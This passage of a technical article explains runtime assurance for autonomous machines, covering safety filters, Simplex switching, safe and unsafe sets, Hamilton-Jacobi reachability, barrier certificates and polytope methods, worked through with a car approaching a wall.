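# Runtime assurance: safety filters and unsafe sets in autonomous control systems

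## What runtime assurance does and how it is put together

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while it operates. A component called a safety filter checks each command before it reaches the machine and changes any that would lead to danger. The commands may come from a human pilot, conventional software or a neural network, and the filter usually passes them through unchanged. Engineers have built safety filters for cars, drones, robot arms, walking exoskeletons, spacecraft and fighter aircraft. In 2016, one pulled an F-16 out of a dive while its student pilot was unconscious. Interest in the method has grown as more controllers appear that nobody knows how to verify by ordinary methods.

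### Controllers that resist verification

Verifying a system means showing that it meets its requirements. For airliners, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires that any failure condition that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, be "extremely improbable". The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines that phrase as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than a century to log a billion hours, so manufacturers cannot show compliance by flying alone and have to rely largely on analysis.

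Engineers can check a simple system by combining analysis with exhaustive tests. According to the FAA circular, exhaustive testing may be impossible or impractical for complex or highly integrated systems, so the FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process in which developers set out every requirement and check the design against it. A neural network fits this process badly because its behaviour comes from training data and no list of requirements explains its individual weights. Some researchers have proved properties of neural controllers, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), says that the complexity of these systems often rules out a rigorous guarantee.

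People are even harder to verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha (2008) describes a surgical patient who controls a morphine pump with a button in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, yet the pump has to be safe however the patient presses the button.

Runtime assurance gives up on verifying the troublesome controller to that standard. Engineers verify something smaller, which stands between the controller and the machine.

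### The parts of the loop

Suppose an experimental program drives a car down a lane that ends in a wall. The car is the *plant*, the system being controlled. Its *state* x is a list of numbers sufficient to predict its motion, here the distance to the wall and the speed. The *input* u is whatever the controller can set directly, here the accelerator and the brake. Braking force is limited, so u must come from a set U of permitted inputs. The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes, given the current state and input. Engineers write them as ẋ = f(x, u) in continuous time, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, or as x⁺ = F(x, u) for a computer that updates its commands in steps, where x⁺ is the next state.

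The driving program is the *primary controller*. It pursues the task, and its output is the desired input, u_des. In an ordinary feedback loop u_des would go straight to the pedals. A runtime assurance system puts three functions in between:

- The *backup controller* continuously computes a safe response to the current state. For the car this can be as crude as full braking.
- The *monitor* takes the state and the desired command and works out whether a safety violation is about to occur.
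- The *decision logic* picks the command that goes to the plant, and settles when the primary controller gets its authority back.

These are functions and need not be separate boxes; a few lines of code may perform all three. From the outside, the whole filter is a single map from the state and the desired input to the actual input:

u_act = φ(x, u_des)

The map must keep the system safe and, subject to that, keep u_act as close as possible to u_des. Designers commonly measure closeness by ‖u_act − u_des‖. If closeness were the only requirement, the filter would pass u_des through unchanged. A filter designed only for safety could lock the brakes forever, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) observe in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, that some customers would return a robot that does nothing.

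### Not yet crashed, no longer safe

What "safe" means here takes some care. The obvious definition starts from the states that must never occur, the *unsafe set*. All other states form the *constraint set*. In symbols, a designer chooses a function h that is nonnegative exactly where the constraint holds, so that the constraint set is

C = {x : h(x) ≥ 0}

and with several constraints each has its own function and all of them must be nonnegative. For the car, h(x) is simply the distance d to the wall.

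Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything and h(x) is still positive, so the state lies in the constraint set. But the car will crash in about 14 thousandths of a second. Even braking at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry road, it would need about 125 metres to stop. At two feet from the wall, it could stop in time only if it were going no faster than about 7 miles an hour. A monitor that checked only h(x) would not raise the alarm until the car hit the wall.

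So the filter needs a smaller set, one that takes the brakes into account. Braking at a constant rate a from speed v uses up a distance v²/(2a). The car can therefore still stop as long as

d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0

whenever it is moving towards the wall. The states that pass this test form a *safe set* S, a part of the constraint set in which the system can be kept for all time. On an icy road a falls and S shrinks, although the wall has not moved and the constraint set is the same as before.

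Two notions of invariance make "for all time" precise. A set is *forward invariant* under a given controller if the system, once inside, never leaves:

x(t₀) ∈ S implies x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

The car's set is forward invariant under full braking. The distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so the margin between them stays constant until the car stops. The same set is not forward invariant under a cruise control that holds 60 miles an hour. Forward invariance depends on both the plant and its controller, so we can't say whether a plant is safe without specifying the controller.

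A set is *control invariant* if some controller using only permitted inputs makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant subset of the constraint set is the *viability kernel*. In the car example, the set S above is the viability kernel because no permitted input stops the car sooner than full braking. If the car is outside S but has not yet hit the wall, no permitted input can prevent the crash.

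Small safe sets are easy to find, such as the set of states in which a car is parked. Hsu and colleagues stress that it is difficult to find one large enough to leave the machine useful.

### Why the primary controller drops out of the argument

Suppose S is forward invariant under the backup controller and the current state x lies in S. The filter computes F(x, u_des), the next state under the desired command. If that state lies in S, the filter passes the command. Otherwise, it sends the backup command, and the next state lies in S by forward invariance. Since the next state is in S in both cases, the system stays in S at every later step by induction.

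This argument depends on the primary controller only through the value u_des, and it holds for every value. The command could come from a careful driver, a drunk driver or a newly retrained network. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that verifying safety becomes no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller.

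In principle, this separation need not reduce performance. Hsu and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which passes every command that keeps the next state inside the viability kernel under any disturbance within stated bounds, and replaces only the rest. With this filter, a controller designed without regard for safety can perform the task as well as the best safe controller. However, nobody can compute the perfect filter for most robots of practical interest. Real filters work with smaller safe sets, and with these the separation does reduce performance.

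The independence also has conditions, which Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) set out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, and they are easier to break than they look. The primary controller must have no way to reach the actuators except through the filter. A less obvious problem arises when the controller can try again after a rejection, as many planners built on learned models do. Repeated attempts can get an unsafe command past the filter even if the planner is not adversarial. Suppose the filter applies a statistical test that wrongly admits an unsafe command 5 percent of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least one unsafe command gets through is 40 percent after ten such commands and 92 percent after fifty.

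The remedy is to certify a whole set of commands at once. Wan and colleagues prove that the chance of executing an uncertifiable command stays within a given bound for every possible primary controller if and only if the chance that the certified set contains any such command stays within the same bound. The car's filter easily meets this condition because its check is an exact calculation on a known state, but a filter whose check is a learned estimate may not.

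Everything above also assumes that the dynamics F describe the real car. If the model is badly wrong, the proof doesn't apply to that car. This may be why Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in the primary controller, even though the guarantee they state holds for any primary controller. They also advise leaving the filter out where a simple controller would do the job or where engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. A filter is one more component to test, and it can fail or, where security matters, be attacked.

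### How filters differ

Filters differ in how they establish that a state is safe. In the *explicit* approach, engineers compute the safe set beforehand and store it as a formula or a table, so the monitor only has to evaluate an inequality such as the one for the car. In the *implicit* approach, the filter simulates the backup controller from the state in question instead of using a stored description of the whole set. It checks that the predicted path violates no constraint and ends in a *backup set*, a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still or circling. Computing a safe set beforehand becomes intractable as the number of state variables grows. Simulation usually remains feasible and handles changing surroundings better, but its errors grow with the length of the prediction.

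Safety filters also differ in how they intervene. A switching filter, usually called a *Simplex* filter, sends either the desired command or the backup command. A correcting filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step and sends the safe command nearest to the desired one. Hobbs and colleagues call this *active set invariance filtering*. If a driver keeps a foot on the accelerator as the car approaches a wall, the switching filter brakes hard at the last moment, while the correcting filter gradually reduces the acceleration and then brakes. The correcting filter gives a smoother ride, but it needs more computation and requires derivatives of the dynamics.

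The two choices are independent of each other, and the tutorial's survey of published systems has entries in all four combinations:

| | Safe set computed beforehand | Safety predicted online |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to a backup | Lane keeping, aircraft conflict resolution | F-16 ground collision avoidance, spacecraft collision avoidance |
| Corrects the command | Lane keeping, robot swarms | Robot arms, exoskeletons |

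Hsu and colleagues describe much the same grid in different terms, dividing monitors into "value-based" and "rollout-based" and interventions into those that switch and those that optimise. They add that every sound filter relies on some fallback policy. Even a correcting filter that never hands control to the fallback preserves the option of doing so.

There are two kinds of backup controller. A *recovery* controller takes over in an emergency and returns control as soon as it can. For example, it might pull an aircraft up, but it cannot complete the flight. A *reversionary* controller takes over permanently and completes the remaining tasks, perhaps less well. The Boeing 777, as Sha describes it, is close to the reversionary pattern. Its normal controller runs new and elaborate software, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with over 25 years of service.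 The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

### Origins and names

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running, even if the new software had faults. Factories had the same problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that had raised a product's yield and quality on a pilot plant. The improvement never reached the real plant, because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and the line manager did not want another attempt. The usual protection, several computers voting on the output, did not help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them, and if they upgrade a majority,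 a bug brings down the system.

Simplex allowed the software versions to issue different commands. The new software could issue any command as long as the plant stayed within its safety limits, with a trusted unit ready to take over. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues used a personal computer to balance an inverted pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran, even if they introduced bugs. They reported that the changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

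Sha gave the principle its slogan in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and later illustrated it with sorting. A program can safely use a fast, unverified sorting routine if it checks the result, which is quick, and falls back on a slow, verified routine when the answer is late or wrong. In a control system, there may be no way to check whether a steering command is correct, but it is enough to check that the simple controller can still cope with the resulting state.

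Correcting filters came from control theory. Most of them are based on mathematical tools called control barrier functions. Hsu and colleagues trace these functions to early work by Wieland and a refinement by Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, who turned them into a practical filter in 2014 and applied it to adaptive cruise control.

Engineers have reinvented runtime assurance many times, so it has many names, including sandboxing, active safety, emergency braking and conflict resolution. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it is called a *shield*. Some papers give these names separate meanings. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses "shield" for a system that rejects or replaces an unsafe command, "safety filter" for one that changes the command as little as possible, and "runtime assurance" only for one that switches to a trusted backup. The tutorial and the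 review use "runtime assurance" more broadly, treating switching to a backup and correcting the command as two ways to build it.

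## Defining the unsafe set and computing the states that lead to it

A safety filter can guard only against hazards that its designers have expressed mathematically. For each hazard, they choose a quantity that the machine can measure or estimate and set a limit on it. Writing the limit often takes one line, but finding the states from which the machine can still stay within it is much harder, because those states depend on the machine's dynamics and permitted inputs.

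### From a hazard to an inequality

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft flying in formation at the same altitude. The hazard is a collision, the measurable quantity is the distance between the aircraft, and the limit is 30 metres. With the lead aircraft at (x_L, y_L) and its wingman at (x_W, y_W), the constraint is

h(x) = √((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0

Other hazards go through the same steps:

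| Hazard | Measurable quantity | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Collision in formation | Distance r between the aircraft | r − 30 ≥ 0 |
| Hitting the ground | Altitude z | z − z_min ≥ 0 |
| Overstressing the airframe | Load factor n (lift divided by weight) | n_max − n ≥ 0 and n − n_min ≥ 0 |
| Leaving a permitted area | Position p relative to a straight fence | b − a·p ≥ 0 |
| Running out of fuel | Fuel remaining m | m ≥ 0 |

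For the fence, a is a unit vector perpendicular to the line and pointing outward, and b sets the line's position, so b − a·p is the distance to the fence. The load factor limit belongs in the table only if the model's state includes the variables that determine load factor, such as airspeed and angle of attack. In a simpler model, where the pilot's command sets the load factor directly, the limit restricts the permitted inputs instead.

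Many functions can describe the same constraint set. For two spacecraft, Hobbs and colleagues use the squared distance minus the squared limit, which changes sign in the same place as the distance minus the limit. Hsu and colleagues recommend the *signed distance* as a typical choice. Outside the unsafe set, it is the distance to the nearest unsafe state, and inside the set, it is minus the distance to the nearest permitted state.

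Several constraints combine into one by taking their minimum:

h(x) = min{h₁(x), …, h_M(x)}

The minimum of the constraint functions, h, is nonnegative exactly when every constraint holds. A drone 4 metres above its altitude floor and 30 metres inside its fence has h = 4. If the units differ, designers can divide each function by a typical value, which changes its size but not its sign. Where either of two conditions is enough, they take the maximum instead. For example, an aircraft may go below the floor if it is inside the approach corridor to a runway. Both operations put a kink in h wherever two constraint functions are equal. The derivative may not exist there, which causes trouble for methods that need it.

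Designers usually add a buffer δ and require h(x) − δ ≥ 0. If each aircraft's position may be wrong by 3 metres, the true distance may be 6 metres less than the measured one, so keeping the aircraft 30 metres apart requires a measured distance of at least 36 metres. A buffer works well for errors of a known size but poorly for momentum. If a car needs 125 metres to stop from 100 miles an hour, a fixed 125-metre buffer would keep it from hitting a wall, but would also prevent it from driving up slowly and parking in front of the wall.

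Some hazards do not fit this form. A limit on the current state cannot express a rule about timing, such as that a drone must never fly more than 20 minutes between charges. Hobbs and colleagues mention temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events, as another way to write such rules. Often, adding a variable to the state is enough. With a timer τ that restarts at the charger, the rule becomes 20 − τ ≥ 0. But every extra variable makes the safe set harder to compute.

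Hsu and colleagues write a tolerated failure rate as a requirement that the probability of never violating the constraint be at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the accepted risk. This requirement is not a region of the state space either. They find it suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are more doubtful about cars, because the rare events that a statistical assessment can miss may be the ones that matter most. No notation helps with a hazard that the sensors miss, such as a child behind a parked van, or one that nobody can define, such as inconsiderate driving. A guarantee therefore covers a specified class of failures under specified operating conditions, and Hsu and colleagues reject the common objection that it promises absolute safety.

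### The car and the wall

The car approaching a wall is simple enough to solve by hand. Let x₁ be its position and x₂ its speed, with the wall at x₁ = 0 and the car at negative positions. The acceleration u lies between −1 and 1, in units that make full braking equal to 1. The dynamics are

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = u

and the constraint is −x₁ ≥ 0.

Suppose the car is moving towards the wall, so x₂ > 0, and brakes fully. Its stopping distance, v²/(2a) as before, is now x₂²/2, so it comes to rest at x₁ + x₂²/2. It has avoided the wall if this position is not positive, which means −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0. No other input can do better. Since u is never below −1, the speed at time t is at least x₂ − t whatever the driver does, so the car is always at least as far forward as it would be under full braking. If the car is standing still or reversing, it only has to be on the right side of the wall. The viability kernel,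 the largest set in which the car can stay safe, is therefore the set where h(x) ≥ 0 with

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² if x₂ > 0
h(x) = −x₁ if x₂ ≤ 0

For a car moving towards the wall, this is the earlier stopping condition multiplied by two. The function h divides the states into three regions:

- In the *collision states*, x₁ > 0 and the car has hit the wall.
- In the *inevitable collision states*, x₁ ≤ 0 but h(x) < 0. The car has not hit anything, and no permitted input can save it.
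- In the *safe states*, h(x) ≥ 0 and full braking still works.

Two units from the wall, the highest safe speed is √(2 × 2) = 2. At a speed of 2.5, h is 4 − 6.25 = −2.25. If the car brakes fully from there, it reaches the wall one time unit later, still moving at √2.25 = 1.5. In general, the impact speed under full braking from any inevitable collision state is √(−h). A filter should still brake the car outside the safe set, because braking reduces the impact speed.

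The formula, which comes from Hobbs and colleagues, is discontinuous at x₂ = 0, where its value jumps from −2x₁ to −x₁. The sign is correct on both sides, so the jump doesn't affect a filter that checks only the sign. A filter that uses the derivative of h would need −2x₁ in both lines, which removes the jump without changing the set.

### Nagumo's condition

For most systems nobody can write down every trajectory, so engineers need a way to check a candidate safe set without doing so. *Nagumo's condition* requires a check only at the edge. Take the set where h(x) ≥ 0 and a controller u(x). If h, the dynamics and the controller are sufficiently smooth, the set is forward invariant if and only if

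∇h(x)·f(x, u(x)) ≥ 0 at every x with h(x) = 0

Here ∇h is the vector of partial derivatives of h, and the product on the left is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. This means h must not be falling when the state is on the edge.

For the car, the curved part of the edge has x₂ > 0 and ∇h = (−2, −2x₂). The product is

−2x₂ − 2x₂u = −2x₂(1 + u)

With full braking, u = −1, the product is zero and the condition holds. With 90 percent braking, it is −0.2x₂, which is negative, so the car leaves the safe set. Full braking is the only permitted input that keeps the car in the safe set on this part of the edge. On the straight part, where x₁ = 0 and the car is reversing, the product is positive for every permitted input.

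The same test shows why the constraint set cannot serve as a safe set. Its edge is the wall, so h(x) = −x₁, which changes at the rate −x₂. This rate is negative whenever the car is moving towards the wall and does not depend on u, so no controller can pass the test. *SafeSpace* (2026), a paper on combining safe sets, notes that constraint sets come from the requirements of the problem and are generally not control invariant.

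Nagumo's condition checks a candidate but does not produce one, so engineers still need a way to find candidates.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Full braking is obviously the best response in the wall example, but the best response is not obvious for a drone caught by a gust between two obstacles. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the best response for every state, along with the best outcome that response can achieve.

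The central object is a *value function*, which *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) defines as

V(x, t) = max over controllers, min over disturbances, min over s in [t, T], of h(x(s))

where h describes the constraint, x(s) is the state at time s on a path that starts from x at time t, and T is the end of the period under study. The last minimum picks out the worst moment on the path. The other two assume the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance, such as wind or an error in the model. If V(x, t) ≥ 0, the controller can respect the constraint until T whatever the disturbance does, and if V(x, t) < 0 the disturbance can force a violation.

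The car shows how V depends on the length of the period. Start it two units from the wall at a speed of 2.5, with no disturbance, and use the distance −x₁ as the constraint function:

| Time covered | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.625 | −1.125 |

An analysis that covers too short a period can classify a state as safe even though a crash is unavoidable. If the period is zero, the car is still two units from the line. Over half a time unit, the best it can do is stay 0.875 units clear. Any period longer than 1 time unit includes the crash. The model has no solid wall to stop the car, so it comes to rest 1.125 units beyond the line after 2.5 time units, and extending the period further doesn't change the result.

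#### Working backwards

A computer finds V by starting at the end. Hsu and colleagues give the rule for a system that moves in steps k = 0, 1, …, H. At the last step there is no future, so V_H(x) = h(x). Before that,

V_k(x) = min{ h(x), max over u, min over d, of V_{k+1}(F(x, u, d)) }

where F gives the next state and d is the disturbance. At each state, the program tries the permitted inputs, finds the most harmful disturbance for each, and keeps the input with the best result. It then takes the smaller of that result and h(x), since a good future does not undo a violation now. It repeats this for earlier and earlier steps until V stops changing, which typically takes finitely many steps. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 then form the viability kernel, and the winning input at each state is a backup controller that keeps the system inside it.

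In continuous time the rule becomes a differential equation. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, state it for a system without disturbances; with them it reads

0 = min{ h(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u, min over d, of ∇V·f(x, u, d) }, with V(x, T) = h(x)

The first term keeps V from exceeding the present value of h. Where V is below h, the second term must be zero, so V stays constant along a path on which both sides act optimally. For the car moving towards the wall, V over a long period is −x₁ − x₂²/2, half the function h found by hand. Its derivative along the path is −x₂(1 + u), which reaches its maximum of zero at full braking.

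#### The disturbance as an opponent

The mathematics comes from the theory of pursuit games. Rufus Isaacs, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 1960s, showed that a game with a winner and a loser can be recast as a game over a quantity. Instead of asking whether a pursuer catches an evader, one asks how small the pursuer can make the distance between them. Safety analysis likewise replaces the question of whether a violation occurs with a calculation of the smallest margin.

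*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of two airliners that the FAA requires to stay five miles apart horizontally. The analysis treats one aircraft as the controller and the other as the disturbance, as though the second pilot were trying to close the gap. The order of max and min in the formula lets the disturbance respond to the controller's current input. Bansal and colleagues explain that a guarantee has to cover every wind that could blow, including whichever is worst for the chosen input, even though nobody believes the wind reacts to the pilot.

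Allowing for the worst-case disturbance shrinks the safe set. Suppose a slope or a tailwind can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. In the worst case, full braking then slows the car at a rate of only 0.8, and the highest safe speed at two units from the wall falls from 2 to √3.2, about 1.79.

Researchers usually describe the unsafe side of the boundary, the states from which a violation within the given period is unavoidable, and call it the *backward reachable tube*. Bansal and colleagues distinguish this from the backward reachable *set*, which covers violations at exactly the final moment. The difference matters for safety because, in a model, a car moving fast towards a thin fence may be on the far side by the final moment, so the set would miss a collision that the tube includes.

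#### The cost of the grid

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability handles nonlinear dynamics, disturbances and sets of any shape, and in principle it excludes no safe states. But it requires a lot of computation. The usual solver stores V at the points of a grid that covers the state space. With 100 points per dimension, the car needs 10⁴ points, a system with three state variables needs 10⁶, and one with eight, such as the two aircraft in formation, needs 10¹⁶. At four bytes each, the values for the eight-variable system would fill 40 petabytes. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, and *From Space to Time* (2025) puts it at five or six.

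Engineers can raise this limit in several ways. The simplest is to choose better variables. Whether two aircraft collide depends on where one is relative to the other, so if each flies at constant speed, two relative coordinates and a relative heading can replace the eight variables. Bansal and colleagues also describe ways to split a system into smaller ones that share some variables. For some systems the split is exact, and researchers have used it on quadrotor models with six and ten state variables. For others, the analysis treats the shared variables as disturbances, which keeps the result safe but makes it more cautious. For linear systems, engineers can use another formula to compute V at a single state by optimisation, without a grid.

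Hardware has improved too. Researchers have typically spent minutes to hours computing each solution and then stored it for use during operation, where it went out of date if the wind or the obstacles changed. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a solver for graphics processors that is fast enough to recompute the set as the machine moves. On one workstation processor, it solved a pursuit problem with three state variables 112 times a second using 51 grid points per dimension, and a four-variable problem 61 times a second using 31. On an embedded computer that fits in a robot, it solved the three-variable problem 66 times a second with a slightly coarser grid.

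Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the computation still grows as quickly with dimension as before. Refining their four-variable grid from 31 to 51 points per dimension raised the solution time from 16 to 222 milliseconds. Their solver took about a tenth of a second on the three-variable problem with 101 points per dimension, or roughly a million cells. At the same time per cell, 10¹⁶ cells would take about 30 years.

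Their tests also show how far a numerical answer can be from the exact one. On the four-variable problem, their solver and an established one from Stanford disagreed by about 7 percent on the size of the unsafe region, although both solved the same equation on the same grid. The difference came from how each program handled the edge of the grid and how strongly it smoothed the solution. When those choices matched, the two agreed to within 0.6 percent. The method doesn't guarantee that such errors overestimate the unsafe region, so a filter built on a grid solution needs a buffer for them.

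Other methods avoid the grid. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) uses random sampling and compares its results with a grid solver's on a game between two rockets, a problem small enough for both methods. Neural networks can approximate V for much larger systems, but their approximations come with no guarantee. Lee and colleagues applied them to a system with 40 state variables, and *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) applies them to benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions.

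Computing a system's motion forward in time under one given controller is easier than finding the best response from every state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) bounds two seconds of motion for six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. Its position bounds are on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 sampled paths.

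### Barrier certificates

A grid answers the safety question for every state. Often it is enough to show that a machine starting in one region never enters another. A *barrier certificate* is a function that proves this without computing any trajectory. Take a system whose controller is already built into its dynamics, ẋ = f(x). The certificate is a function h such that

- h(x) ≥ 0 at every starting state,
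- h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state,
- ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 everywhere.

The function h starts nonnegative, and the third condition means that it never decreases. It therefore can never become negative, so the system can never reach an unsafe state.

*Engineering and Business Applications of Sum of Squares Polynomials* (2019) works through a small case with two state variables:

ẋ = y,  ẏ = −x + x³/3 − y

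The starting states fill a disc of radius 0.5 around the point (1.5, 0), and the unsafe states fill a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). A computer search found a certificate of degree 4. The curve where it equals zero runs between the discs, and no path from the first disc crosses it. This result covers all of the infinitely many starting states, of which simulation could have tested only some.

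#### How the search works

It is hard to check that a polynomial is never negative. It is much easier to check that it is a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. For example,

x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y²

Searching for a polynomial that is a sum of squares is a *semidefinite program*, a type of convex optimisation problem for which good solvers exist. Requiring a sum of squares is stricter than requiring the polynomial to be nonnegative, which is all engineers need, but a computer can check it.

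The program can also restrict a condition to a region by using a multiplier. The starting disc is the set where g = 0.25 − (x − 1.5)² − y² is nonnegative. The program searches for h and a multiplier σ, itself a sum of squares, such that h − σg is a sum of squares. Inside the disc, σ and g are both nonnegative, so h ≥ σg ≥ 0. Outside, g is negative, so the condition does not force h to be nonnegative. The program handles the unsafe disc in the same way.

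If the program must also design the controller, two unknown polynomials multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. Programs then alternate between the unknowns, fixing one and solving for the other. Each round is reliable, but the sequence may settle on a suboptimal certificate.

#### What the certificate proves and what it misses

If the solver's arithmetic is sound, a certificate is a complete proof for the model, but the model has to be polynomial. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (Chun, Mousavi and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the sine of a quadrotor's roll angle θ with θ − 0.166θ³. Within the allowed 15 degrees of roll, the error is below two parts in 100,000, but strictly speaking the proof covers only the polynomial.

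*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that failure to find a certificate does not show whether the system is safe. A safe system may need a polynomial of higher degree. The search can also miss a valid certificate of the degree it is using, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

The third condition, that h never decreases anywhere, also makes the certified region smaller than necessary. Wang, Han and Egerstedt (2018), in *Permissive Barrier Certificates for Safe Stabilization Using Sum-of-squares*, compared it with a weaker condition that lets h decrease inside the safe set, provided that the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero at the boundary. On the same two-variable system as above, with slightly different discs, the weaker condition certified a much larger region. Control barrier functions also use this weaker condition.

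### Lyapunov level sets

An older way to get a safe set comes from the study of stability. A *Lyapunov function* W is zero at the resting point, positive around it, and always falling as the system moves, like the energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction. If W keeps falling throughout the region where W(x) ≤ c, the system can never leave that region. If the region also contains no unsafe state, it is a safe set, with h(x) = c − W(x). Engineers choose the largest c that satisfies both conditions. For polynomial systems, the sum-of-squares search can also find W.

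This proves more than safety requires, because it also shows that the system settles at the resting point. A car that reverses away from the wall forever is safe but never settles. W also determines the region's shape, so if W is quadratic, the region is an ellipsoid centred on the resting point. Whatever its shape, the region must stop growing as soon as it touches one obstacle, even if there is plenty of room on the other side.

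Wang and colleagues measured how much smaller the Lyapunov region is than the region found by searching for a barrier. They started the search from the Lyapunov region, which the search can shift and reshape, and proved that the best result is never smaller than that starting region. In examples with several obstacles, the barrier region grew until it touched all of them. In an example with three state variables and no obstacles, it had almost four times the volume of the Lyapunov region (297.4 percent more).

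The example used the simplest Lyapunov function available, the squared distance from the resting point, and a better choice would have narrowed the gap. Two of the three variables decay to zero on their own and the third then follows, so the system comes to rest from every starting state. The true region is therefore the whole space, and both methods missed almost all of it.

### Polytopes for linear systems

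Computers can calculate exactly with whole sets of states if the next state depends linearly on the current state and input, and every constraint is a linear inequality. The constraint set is then a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces such as a polygon or a box. The basic procedure starts with the constraint set and removes every state from which all permitted inputs lead out of the set. It repeats this with the remaining states until a pass removes nothing.

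The car shows what happens. If it chooses a new acceleration once per time unit, the next state is

x₁⁺ = x₁ + x₂ + u/2,  x₂⁺ = x₂ + u

The constraint set is x₁ ≤ 0. Since full braking is always the best choice, the first pass adds the requirement x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2, the second adds x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, and pass k adds

x₁ + kx₂ ≤ k²/2

Each new line touches the curve x₁ = −x₂²/2, the edge of the true safe set, at speed k. The passes build a polygon around the curve, one side at a time. If the car has a top speed of 5, the sixth pass removes nothing and the procedure stops. Without a top speed, it would never stop. *The Maximal Positively Invariant Set* (2017) notes that a similar procedure for systems without a control input may also never finish unless the system meets further conditions.

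The polygon lies outside the curve, so it includes some unsafe states. For example, a car at the wall with a speed of 0.5 passes every test. Under full braking it is back at the wall one time unit later, but halfway through it is 0.125 units beyond the wall. This violation goes undetected because the calculation covers only whole time units. Hsu and colleagues warn that every method that works in steps has this gap, and engineers have to close it with a buffer or a separate check between steps.

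Stopping early is dangerous when the procedure works from the outside in, because an unfinished set still contains states from which a violation is unavoidable. Working from the inside out avoids this problem. The computer starts with a small control invariant set, often a single resting point, and adds all the states that can reach it in one step, then in two, and so on. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) shows that every set in this sequence is control invariant, and that the sequence approaches the largest control invariant set if the constraint set is closed and bounded. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) calls this an "anytime" algorithm. Engineers can stop it after any step and use the current set, losing only the safe states it has not yet reached.

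Linear systems with many state variables are still difficult, because the number of faces can grow rapidly with each pass. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) states that even one step is often prohibitively complex in high dimensions, and proposes a test that avoids the most computationally demanding operation. A sequel, *Computing control invariant sets in high dimension is easy* (2018), uses convex optimisation to find invariant polytopes. Another option is to fix the number and direction of the faces in advance and look for the largest set of that shape. These methods produce a set that is smaller than the exact answer but feasible to compute.

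An obstacle, such as a pillar in the middle of a room, makes the constraint set *non-convex*, meaning that a straight line between two permitted positions can pass through a forbidden one. *Computation of the maximal invariant set of discrete-time linear systems* (2019) described the exact calculation for general non-convex constraints as unsolved, even for linear systems.

### Backup sets

Engineers who cannot compute a large safe set can start from a backup set, a small set that they know from experience to be safe. For cars and aircraft that can hover, this can be the states where the vehicle is stopped. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so their designers use loiter circles in clear air.

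A spacecraft can stay safe by following a suitable orbit. Hobbs and colleagues consider a chaser spacecraft near a target in a circular orbit. With the right initial velocity and its engine off, the chaser drifts around the target once per orbit, on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Its closest approach is half the width of the ellipse. If that is at least the required distance, the chaser meets the separation constraint forever, and it also meets the fuel constraint because drifting uses no fuel. The chaser can also wait at rest relative to the target, ahead of or behind it on the same orbit.

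Whether such a set is safe depends on what the model includes. A stopped car is safe if nothing else moves, but in a motorway lane other vehicles do. An aircraft circling above its altitude floor burns fuel, so its loiter circle is no longer safe for all time once the model includes fuel. Backup sets can also be too thin. The set of states with a speed of exactly zero has no volume, so the slightest push takes the machine out of it. Hobbs and colleagues advise pairing such a set with a controller that returns the machine to it, or finding a larger invariant region around the set.

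#### From a small set to a large one

The backup set is only a seed. Let φ(τ; x) be the state that the system reaches from x after running the backup controller for a time τ, and let B be the backup set. The states from which the controller reaches B safely within a time T are

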